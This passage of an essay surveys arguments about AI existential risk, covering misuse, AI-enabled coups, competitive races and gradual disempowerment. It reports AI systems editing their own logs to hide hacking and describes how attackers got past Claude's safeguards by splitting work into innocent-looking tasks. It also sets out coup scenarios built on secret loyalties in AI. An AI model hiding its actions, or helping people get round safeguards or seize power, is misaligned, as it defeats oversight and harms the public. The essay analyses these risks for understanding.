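Garfinkel is a clear example of someone who joined because of the original argument and later came to doubt it. A reader of Adamczewski's piece suggested that the field's boundaries might also have moved. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but nobody counted them as part of the AI safety community. If the community later let them in, its reasons for concern would have changed without anyone changing their mind.

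Ngo also faced the objection that every important field attracts newcomers who disagree and has founders who change their minds, so such changes count against AI safety only if there are more of them than one would expect in an important field. Ngo answered that he had found more of them than he had assumed, so he had to lower his opinion of the original arguments a little, from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Both arguments depend on whether reasons change more often in fields whose problem is imaginary than in fields whose problem is real. Nobody has measured this, so changes in the arguments are a good reason to re-examine them but not to reject them.

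Sometimes people change their reasons because they have learned something. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo judges that events have vindicated Christiano's expectation of much slower progress than Yudkowsky predicted. If so, those who gave up the sudden jump were right to. The suspicious case would be someone who gave it up and did not lower their estimate of the risk at all. But Ngo also accuses AI safety researchers of "extremely motivated reasoning" on another matter, the excuses they found for work that made AI more capable. That makes it harder to trust the community to notice its own drift. (Ngo himself later came to see several of his six arguments as facets of a single core argument.)

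Ngo credits Beth Barnes with a different reply, which is to consider how people might have worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. They might have worried that the weapons would be used deliberately, go off by accident, destabilise politics, or set off a much larger chain reaction than expected. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s could have included people with each of these worries, and its overall concern would have been entirely reasonable.

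This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a mixture of reasons discredits a movement. Three of the worries match misuse, accident and structural risk. But the answer doesn't help much in judging how large the danger is. A campaigner who believed that a runaway chain reaction would kill everyone, and then learned that it wouldn't, should have kept fearing nuclear war but thought human extinction less likely. Similarly, someone who gives up the goal premise can keep worrying about AI, but still needs an argument that the remaining dangers are existential.

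### Transformative but normal

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor give the most developed account of what follows if people keep control of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in charge of it.

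Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to be slow because a technology has most of its effects only after people put it to use. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

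Narayanan and Kapoor think people should guard against harm by limiting how much power they give AI systems, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and permissions no wider than each task requires. This approach does not rely on AI having good goals. If it works, even a system with bad goals could do only limited damage, so the goal premise matters much less.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same approach to the remaining risks. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and companies in many other industries competed by cutting corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars are following the same course. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead.

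On misuse, they point out that an AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most of the effort into defences such as email filters, and into screening for people who try to obtain the means to make biological weapons. More broadly, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to cope with whatever goes wrong.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule become *more* important if AI is a normal technology, because they come from people using AI for their own ends. But it considers these risks unlikely to be existential. It calls catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Similarly, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, then ruled out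 the danger with better measurements. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no further observation is likely to settle whether it will happen.

By their argument, it also matters which reason people give. Keeping powerful AI in very few hands may make sense if the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it makes things worse by concentrating power if the danger is people abusing AI. So anyone who drops the original argument but keeps the policies it supported could increase the risks they now say they fear.

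The case has gaps on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, so they don't address the threat to nuclear deterrence. They admit that regulation has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They also admit that a company might become so powerful that its mistakes could bring down civilisation, and their remedy is to stop any company from becoming that powerful. Authoritarian rule could still be an existential risk if AI made it permanent.

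Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position and added a condition to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He was not very worried about that possibility. In a separate note, he wrote that even when AI does every task that people can specify, people still have to do the work that connects those tasks, which keeps them in control. He thinks that control could break down if AI development became a fully closed loop, and he would rather regulate such a loop than limit computing power.

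Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion may well follow if people keep control, but some of the most important developers plan to give much of it up. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI soon do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually doing little more than reading results and reports. The 2025 essay predicted that market forces would favour keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. The companies' plans count against that prediction, at least inside the companies. Piper also describes recent systems hacking computers and editing their own logs to hide it, sometimes when nobody had asked them to.

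### The turn towards human power

In May 2026 Michelle Hutchinson described another change of emphasis. Ten years earlier, by her account, longtermists (people who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the very distant future) had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. Now they were much more often concerned with outcomes that most people would survive, such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power.

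This puzzled her, because extinction is almost the only event that clearly affects the future permanently. The effects of most attempts to change history fade within years or centuries. Tyrants also usually want other people around, while an AI with alien goals might have no use for people.

Hutchinson found three developments that could justify the change. Alignment looked more promising than some people had expected, since AI systems could often work out what someone wanted from a short, vague request. AI had progressed steadily and fairly fast, which gave ambitious people time to plan how to control it but might not give governments time to stop them. American government was in a worse state than she would have hoped, with less respect for the separation of powers and more hostility to safety laws.

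Hutchinson also listed causes that could have changed people's views without giving them good reasons. The upheaval on OpenAI's board had made it frighteningly vivid that people in the industry were pursuing power. Political division in the United States made protecting democracy feel urgent. The AI safety movement had also gained allies who found extinction far-fetched but the concentration of power plausible, which gave its members an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to talk about power. She decided to give somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but worried that she was partly just following the mood around her.

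Her list helps test the charge of justification drift. Of her three good reasons, only the progress in alignment directly weakens the original argument. The other two make a human seizure of power more likely and are compatible with any view of AI's goals, so someone persuaded by them can worry more about human power without conceding the original argument. One reply to Hutchinson also pointed out that AI safety still received perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on extreme human power. A person could therefore want to move resources to the neglected problem while still thinking misaligned AI is the bigger one.

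The best available figures come from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting held in February 2026. Fifty-nine of them agreed to let the organisers publish their survey answers. Asked whether the community should put more or less into various problems, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from taking over with the help of AI. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78 for that problem and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards putting more into work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. In a separate survey at the summit, 16 people ranked the concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second.

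These numbers are very weak evidence. Even if the 59 had been a random sample, the share wanting more work on human takeover, 73%, would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If answers typically differed from the average by about one point, −0.14 would be indistinguishable from zero. The sample was also far from random, because the organisers chose whom to invite and the respondents chose whether to share their answers. Some respondents had already read popular memos that called for more attention to human takeover, though the organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading them. The question was ambiguous too, since some respondents may have been dividing a fixed budget while others thought every budget should grow. With only 16 people, inviting two or three different guests could have changed the ranking.

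The same 59 people gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. To test for justification drift, we would want to know how much of their estimate each person attributed to AI with goals of its own, how much to people using AI, and how those shares had changed over the years. The published results don't give those shares or compare the estimates with the same people's earlier answers.

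## The view that the danger passes to the people directing the AI

Obedient AI could still be strong enough to overpower humanity if whoever directs it ordered it to. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies in the transition to artificial general intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that AI which always tries to do what its operators want would give them enormous power. He argues that someone would almost certainly abuse that power eventually, and that the result could be human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

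Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that anyone who accepts the original argument that a disobedient AI could conquer the world should believe an obedient one could too. They imagine artificial general intelligence that beats people at practically every kind of intellectual work. If such a system could disempower humanity for its own ends, they reason, it could also do so for the ends of whoever controls it.

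The motive is better supported in this argument than in the original. Bostrom had to argue from instrumental convergence that an AI would want power, whereas many people in history have wanted power and taken it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely.

The view is less convincing about how anyone would get so far ahead. Friederich writes about people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on obedient AI. If a dozen rival organisations had AI of about equal strength, none of them could simply overpower the rest. A person who wants to rule the world with AI therefore needs the kind of lead that Bostrom expected from a sudden jump, though someone who wants to rule only one country may need a much smaller lead.

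### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Deliberate misuse of very capable AI requires a system that does roughly what its user wants, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that starts pursuing something else halfway through. Alignment research aims to produce such systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that progress in alignment probably makes a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by people more likely.

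Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off because they don't think catastrophe follows either way. In a strict dilemma, misaligned AI would cause one disaster and aligned AI another. Friederich comes close to describing such a dilemma when he argues that an aligned AI, by definition, will do anything its operators ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger from aligned AI depends on whom it serves. An AI aligned with a small group may override the interests of everyone else, but an AI aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out.

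Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power itself, but not well enough to reliably help someone else seize it. Another might follow orders well enough to commit one terrible crime and still be liable to take over later. Some misaligned systems might not be very dangerous, for example because their goals are limited in time or because they follow habits learned in training and do little planning.

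An AI is *statically* aligned with someone if its goals match theirs now, and *dynamically* aligned if its goals keep matching theirs as they change. A statically aligned AI may be no use for a scheme its owner thinks up later, but it may also become misaligned as the owner's wishes change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect dynamic alignment to carry the greater risk of misuse. Human-directed AI is dynamically aligned, so an AI without goals of its own would be the kind whose misuse worries them more.

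They then ask which alignment techniques could make misuse worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. In constitutional AI, another model compares the answers, guided by written principles. Developers use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a poisoner as well as to a chemist. Training for harmlessness makes the model less likely to help the poisoner, but a small amount of further training can undo it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the second method, acknowledges that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

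Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, has the same problem. A developer can use it to make a model more honest or more deceptive.

The risk from each technique depends on who can use it. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to talk it out of its restrictions, but retraining it requires more access. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, so only its developers and anyone who steals the model can use it, unless a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs. Such research doesn't give anyone a new way to steer the model, although a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be hard to repair.

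Refusing misuse is hard to reconcile with accepting correction. A highly capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed. Building tools instead of agents lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, because a tool can't refuse. An agent that accepts any correction is also open to misuse, because whoever gains control of it can give it a new purpose. One option is to let the AI refuse its immediate user on the authority of someone else, such as a court or a legislature. It would still be following a goal that people gave it, but they would have to decide whose instructions take priority.

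Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their case is speculative and covers only a few techniques, and nobody has measured how much the risk of misuse grows as alignment improves. The risks of misuse and misalignment can also rise together. Someone who relies on AI to seize power has to sideline the people who might have restrained the AI, which would leave it in a very strong position if it turned out to be less obedient than it seemed. Many social measures reduce both risks, including independent assessments before release, legal liability, checks on who is buying access, and anything that slows a race between companies or states.

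### Many people with the means of mass harm

Misuse could cause an existential catastrophe in two ways. AI could give many people the means to kill on an enormous scale, or it could let a few people take power and keep it.

Very few people today have the skill to create a dangerous new pathogen, and hardly any of them want to. AI that supplied the missing expertise would enlarge this group, and a large group can be dangerous even if almost everyone in it is harmless. Suppose each person in the group has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1% with 100 people and about 63% with 10,000.

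Those numbers are invented, and the evidence on how much AI helps is mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which people who planned a biological attack with a language model and the internet did not do significantly better than people who had only the internet. They also cite later evidence from AI companies that newer models give more help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would give such help.

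A language model can give an attacker information, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill and equipment, which the model can't provide. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect artificial general intelligence to overcome this limit, since by definition it could do what a very capable group of experts can do, and it might control robots.

### A few people who no longer need help

Taking over a country has always required many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but the commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in established democracies. *Tom Davidson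 on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the paper by the podcaster Daniel Filan, starts with how people stage coups without AI, which makes it easier to see what AI would change.

First, armies, police forces and ministries give more and more of their work to AI, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. Nobody needs to be plotting at this stage. But each soldier or official who is replaced is one fewer person who could refuse an illegal order, stall it or tell a journalist.

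Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways somebody could gain control over whom the AI obeys. A head of state or a general could insist on systems that are openly loyal to them personally. The leader of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to build their power until they were ready to act. An AI with a secret loyalty would look misaligned to everyone except the person it served, which gives some appeal to Ngo's proposal to merge misuse and misalignment.

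The seizure itself no longer depends on persuading thousands of people to join, because the plotters' AI forces do as they are told. This may work even if AI is far from replacing all human soldiers. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to be on the winning side, which is why plotters rush to take over broadcasting stations and announce that they have won. A plotter with enough machines that are certain to obey could make that announcement believable, and the remaining human soldiers might then side with the plotter.

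Finally, the new rulers have to stay in power. Dictators normally depend on people to spy, make arrests and collect taxes, and on everyone else to keep the economy running. If AI did most of this work, general strikes and mutinies would lose much of their force.

Replacement is the most distant of these steps, because almost all soldiers and officials are still human. A secret loyalty would also have to survive extensive testing, and the engineers who built it could expose it. That protection weakens if AI takes over most of the engineering, as Piper reports OpenAI and Anthropic intend. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against misuse that bind even a company's leaders, audits that look for secret loyalties, and government purchases from several independent suppliers, so that no one person commands all the machines.

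On this account, a national coup is more plausible than Friederich's world takeover scenario, because the plotter starts with legitimate authority over part of the state and doesn't need AI stronger than everyone else's. But a coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if that country went on to dominate the others, or if AI helped similar regimes take hold almost everywhere.

### What AI can already do under direction

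All of this assumes that AI can carry out hostile orders well. The best recent evidence is about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports its hardest test so far, in which a model had to break into a simulated company network without human help. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but the institute planted none in this one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. A security firm helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

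| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. Progress has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete an older simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute recorded only three successes in the model's ten attempts.

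However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down. All 12 successes were against the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed against others.

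The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the best-protected targets may still be out of reach. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Irregular's easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those in the top category, "Elite".

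A case from the previous year involved real victims and a model with its safeguards on. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got past the safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing defences.

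Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, and some security researchers complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Still, the campaign is a clear example of AI doing most of the work of a harmful project while people choose the purpose, though stealing data from a few organisations is harm on a much smaller scale than overthrowing a government.

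### Defenders, safeguards and limits on access

An obvious reply is that defenders have AI too. By autumn 2026 they were using it on a large scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Officials said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and they had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

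Defenders also face obstacles that attackers don't. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can try something and see whether it works, while a company that lets AI reconfigure its network might cut off its customers.

By late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far most of the harm seems to fall on organisations that neglect basic security, but the AI Security Institute's test suggests that better-protected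 organisations may not be safe for long.

The balance between attack and defence in computing is a poor guide to other fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but developing, making and administering a vaccine can take many months while a disease spreads. In a coup, comparing attack with defence may not make sense at all. The army and police are supposed to defend the constitution, but if their AI obeys the person leading the coup, making that AI more capable only helps that person.

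Another reply is that companies can stop misuse with safeguards and access controls. OpenAI reports that it needed stronger protections against cyber abuse to prepare Astra for release. Such protections probably stop many casual users, and they let a company watch for suspicious activity, which is how Anthropic caught the espionage campaign. But the determined attackers behind that campaign still got round them for a while. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that no AI company has prevented misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts.

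Access limits also become less effective as other developers catch up. In tests during 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. It later found a smaller gap. Its comparison did not include the large improvements that came with Claude Mythos Preview, so open-weight models may take longer to match those. The attackers the NCSC described were already using cheap open models and buying access to other models from illegal resellers. A delay of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

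Safeguards of this kind mostly restrain customers. A company's leaders can remove the safeguards, and a government may be able to force them to. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limits on access can even make a seizure of power easier. In the pathogen example, cutting the number of people with access from 10,000 to 100 makes a catastrophe much less likely, but those 100 people may be the ones who would attempt a coup. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want AI projects to share their most capable systems with several institutions that can check one another, which doesn't require releasing the systems to everybody.

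### Tyranny or extinction

Hutchinson noted that tyrants usually want other people around, so even a successful takeover by people would probably leave most of humanity alive. This is a serious objection for anyone who uses "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction.

Mass access to weapons is the more likely way for misuse to cause extinction, since it takes only one group that wants to kill everyone or loses control of what it releases. Such groups are rare. The usual example of one with apocalyptic beliefs and scientific resources is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed over a dozen people. Vold and Harris point out that anything that wipes out humanity directly has to reach everyone, and judge direct extinction from AI even less probable than extinction through its later effects. A pandemic that spared remote islands might be the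 worst event in history and still leave enough people to rebuild.

Most of the existential risk from misuse therefore probably comes from tyranny, and that risk depends on whether a tyranny could become permanent and worldwide. Past dictatorships have ended through revolt, defeat in war, quarrels among the rulers or the death of the leader. AI could plausibly prevent revolts and mutinies, and a regime that ruled everywhere would face no foreign army. Quarrels and death are harder to prevent, and a successor who inherited obedient AI could relax the regime with a single order.

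A founder who wanted to rule out that possibility could order the AI to enforce the same laws forever and ignore anyone who tried to change them. The AI would then no longer accept correction. After the founder's death it would be enforcing aims that perhaps nobody alive wanted, and a danger that began with perfectly obedient AI would have become a danger from AI with independent goals.

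## The view that competition and dependence can do the harm

Some writers think humanity could lose its future without anyone trying to seize power, even if every AI does what its owner asks and every owner means well. In their scenarios, companies, governments and armies do what their circumstances reward, and together they produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

The strongest version of the argument rests on two claims about people and doesn't depend on what an AI wants. Competitors tend to give up things they value when those things slow them down, and institutions treat people well partly because those institutions need them. Very capable AI could make competition fiercer and people less necessary. Once institutions no longer needed people, any company or country that went back to relying on them would fall behind its competitors, so the change could be permanent.

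### Races that reward cutting safety

Allan Dafoe argued in a 2020 essay on AI governance that intense competition pushes competitors to sacrifice something they value if doing so gives them an advantage. Safety is the usual example, but Dafoe thought the same could happen to privacy, equality or any other human value. He called this value erosion, and thought it could eventually fill the world with countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values.

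One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since parents pay extra for safe car seats and manufacturers advertise them. Dafoe answered that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. Customers will pay to protect themselves, but they have much less reason to pay to protect everyone else from a catastrophe. He added that the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest when rivals are nearly even, because a little extra effort can then decide the winner. A company far ahead or far behind gains less by skimping.

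Suppose two labs are building very powerful AI, and each can work carefully or rush. The risk of catastrophe is 1% if both are careful, 9% if one rushes, and 10% if both rush. When both are rushing, one lab switching to careful work lowers the risk by only one percentage point, while both switching lowers it by nine. By the counterfactual test, this risk is largely structural.

Some more invented numbers show why sensible people might end up in the worst case. Suppose each lab has an even chance of winning the race if both make the same choice, and a 90% chance if it alone speeds. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad for each lab as winning would be good. Against a careful rival, speeding raises a lab's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by eight. Weighted by ten, the added risk outweighs the gain, so the lab is better off taking care.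 Against a speeding rival, the gain is still 40 points but the added risk is only one point, so the lab is better off speeding.

Each lab would therefore take care if it could count on the other to do the same. Inspections that both labs trusted might be enough to give them that assurance. If a catastrophe were only four times as bad as winning was good, each lab would do better by speeding whatever the other did, and someone would have to enforce an agreement to take care.

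Armies are under similar pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that a country that declines to adopt superior military AI may look irresponsible. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep people in control of their weapons. Human control helped the world avoid nuclear war, partly because people could disobey orders. An AI that always obeys would remove that protection.

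But a race can only multiply a danger that already exists. The 1% and the 10% in the example must have some cause, and many people who worry about races have misaligned AI in mind. If AI always accepts correction, neglecting safety matters only to the extent that it allows accidents and misuse.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Dependence could do harm even if nobody neglected safety. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the influence that comes from being needed because we have never seen a society without it.

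Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American output for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere. A company that insists on close human oversight loses to one that lets AI decide quickly. Companies and workers who expect automation also invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so good early results would not be reliable evidence of what comes later.

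States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Such a government can pay off the elites and the army, and it has less reason to listen to anyone else. AI would also do much of the work of police and soldiers, who can now refuse to fire on a crowd.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, an idea could spread even while it harmed everyone who believed it. AI could also test ideas much faster than people could learn to resist the bad ones.

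Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a working system to repair a failing one moves the problem from one to the other. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their living. The state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them, and the companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state.

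On this view, there are two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure basic necessities, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains they depend on. Owning shares might not protect them for long. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

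This account is harder to sustain if every AI obeys somebody, because the wealth and influence that workers and voters lose must then go to whoever gives the orders. That society would be very unequal, but people would still control it. Kulveit and colleagues go further, suggesting that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, or that almost all economic activity might serve purposes irrelevant to humans. But an AI that owned itself and pursued such purposes would have goals of its own.

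Competition can also lead to a similar result. An owner who spent heavily on human welfare might lose ground to owners who reinvested everything. All of them could still command their AI, but they might feel forced to give the same commands. This is probably the best reading of Kulveit and colleagues' claim that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its instructions.

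### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning the world into paperclips. An *accumulative* one begins with smaller disruptions that gradually make society less able to recover from shocks, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does very little harm by itself.

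Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Criminals have taken over millions of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

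No AI in this story needs goals of its own, but the story does involve several people who intend harm. Terrorists use AI to develop pathogens, and somebody organises the attack on the power grids. Her definition is broader than this example, since a solar storm could also cut off the electricity. A purely structural version would need to show that society could become that fragile with less criminal activity.

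Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered. Greater connection also does not explain why survivors could never rebuild.

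### Which scenarios work with obedient AI

People often group these arguments with other scenarios that unfold slowly or involve many actors, and in which no single AI seizes the world. But a slow scenario can still depend on AI with its own goals. We can test whether it does by imagining that every AI accepts correction and asking whether the scenario would still end the same way.

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure quickly. It is easier to learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than how to help them work out whether they should. So companies pursue profit by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers convince investors that their money is doing good when it is not. For a while people notice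 such problems and correct them. Eventually the whole system becomes too complicated to understand, and millions of AI systems pursuing simple targets work against any large reform.

Richard Ngo at first read Christiano's story as one about narrow tools that competition makes harmful, but withdrew that reading after a discussion. The text supports his change of mind, because Christiano presents the story as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and an adviser who deceives a client is not trying to do what the client wants. Independent goals are even more clearly necessary to the second part, in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well until a crisis, when they stop cooperating.

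Some of the first part might still apply even if AI is obedient. A minister could order an AI to reduce recorded crime, and the AI could do this by making crimes harder to report. That would be bad government, but the minister or a successor could change the order. This leaves open what would make such mistakes permanent.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposed five reasons why people might fail to correct the harm: short-term incentives, companies' influence over regulators, real uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, dependence on AI, and resistance by the AI itself. Only the last requires the AI to have goals of its own. The others could delay a correction for a long time, but they don't obviously make it impossible. Dependence makes AI hard to remove, but people may still be able to repair it. YouTube, for example, first had its recommendation system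 maximise clicks and later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which humanity goes extinct with no single culprit. Companies adopt software that can manage staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so regulators find it hard to show that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve human interests, nobody can stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

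Critch told the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ended the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Competition keeps the process going in the production web. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction.

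Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the AI systems in this story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. The companies' true objectives are networks of numbers that nobody understands, and their owners can't shut them down. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that wanted to help its shareholders would not explain to the board what was happening.

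Critch answered with a more precise version. At first the automated executive consults the board regularly. The board finds the meetings slow the company down, so it tells the executive to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. This version does work with obedient AI, at least until the boards lose the ability to step in.

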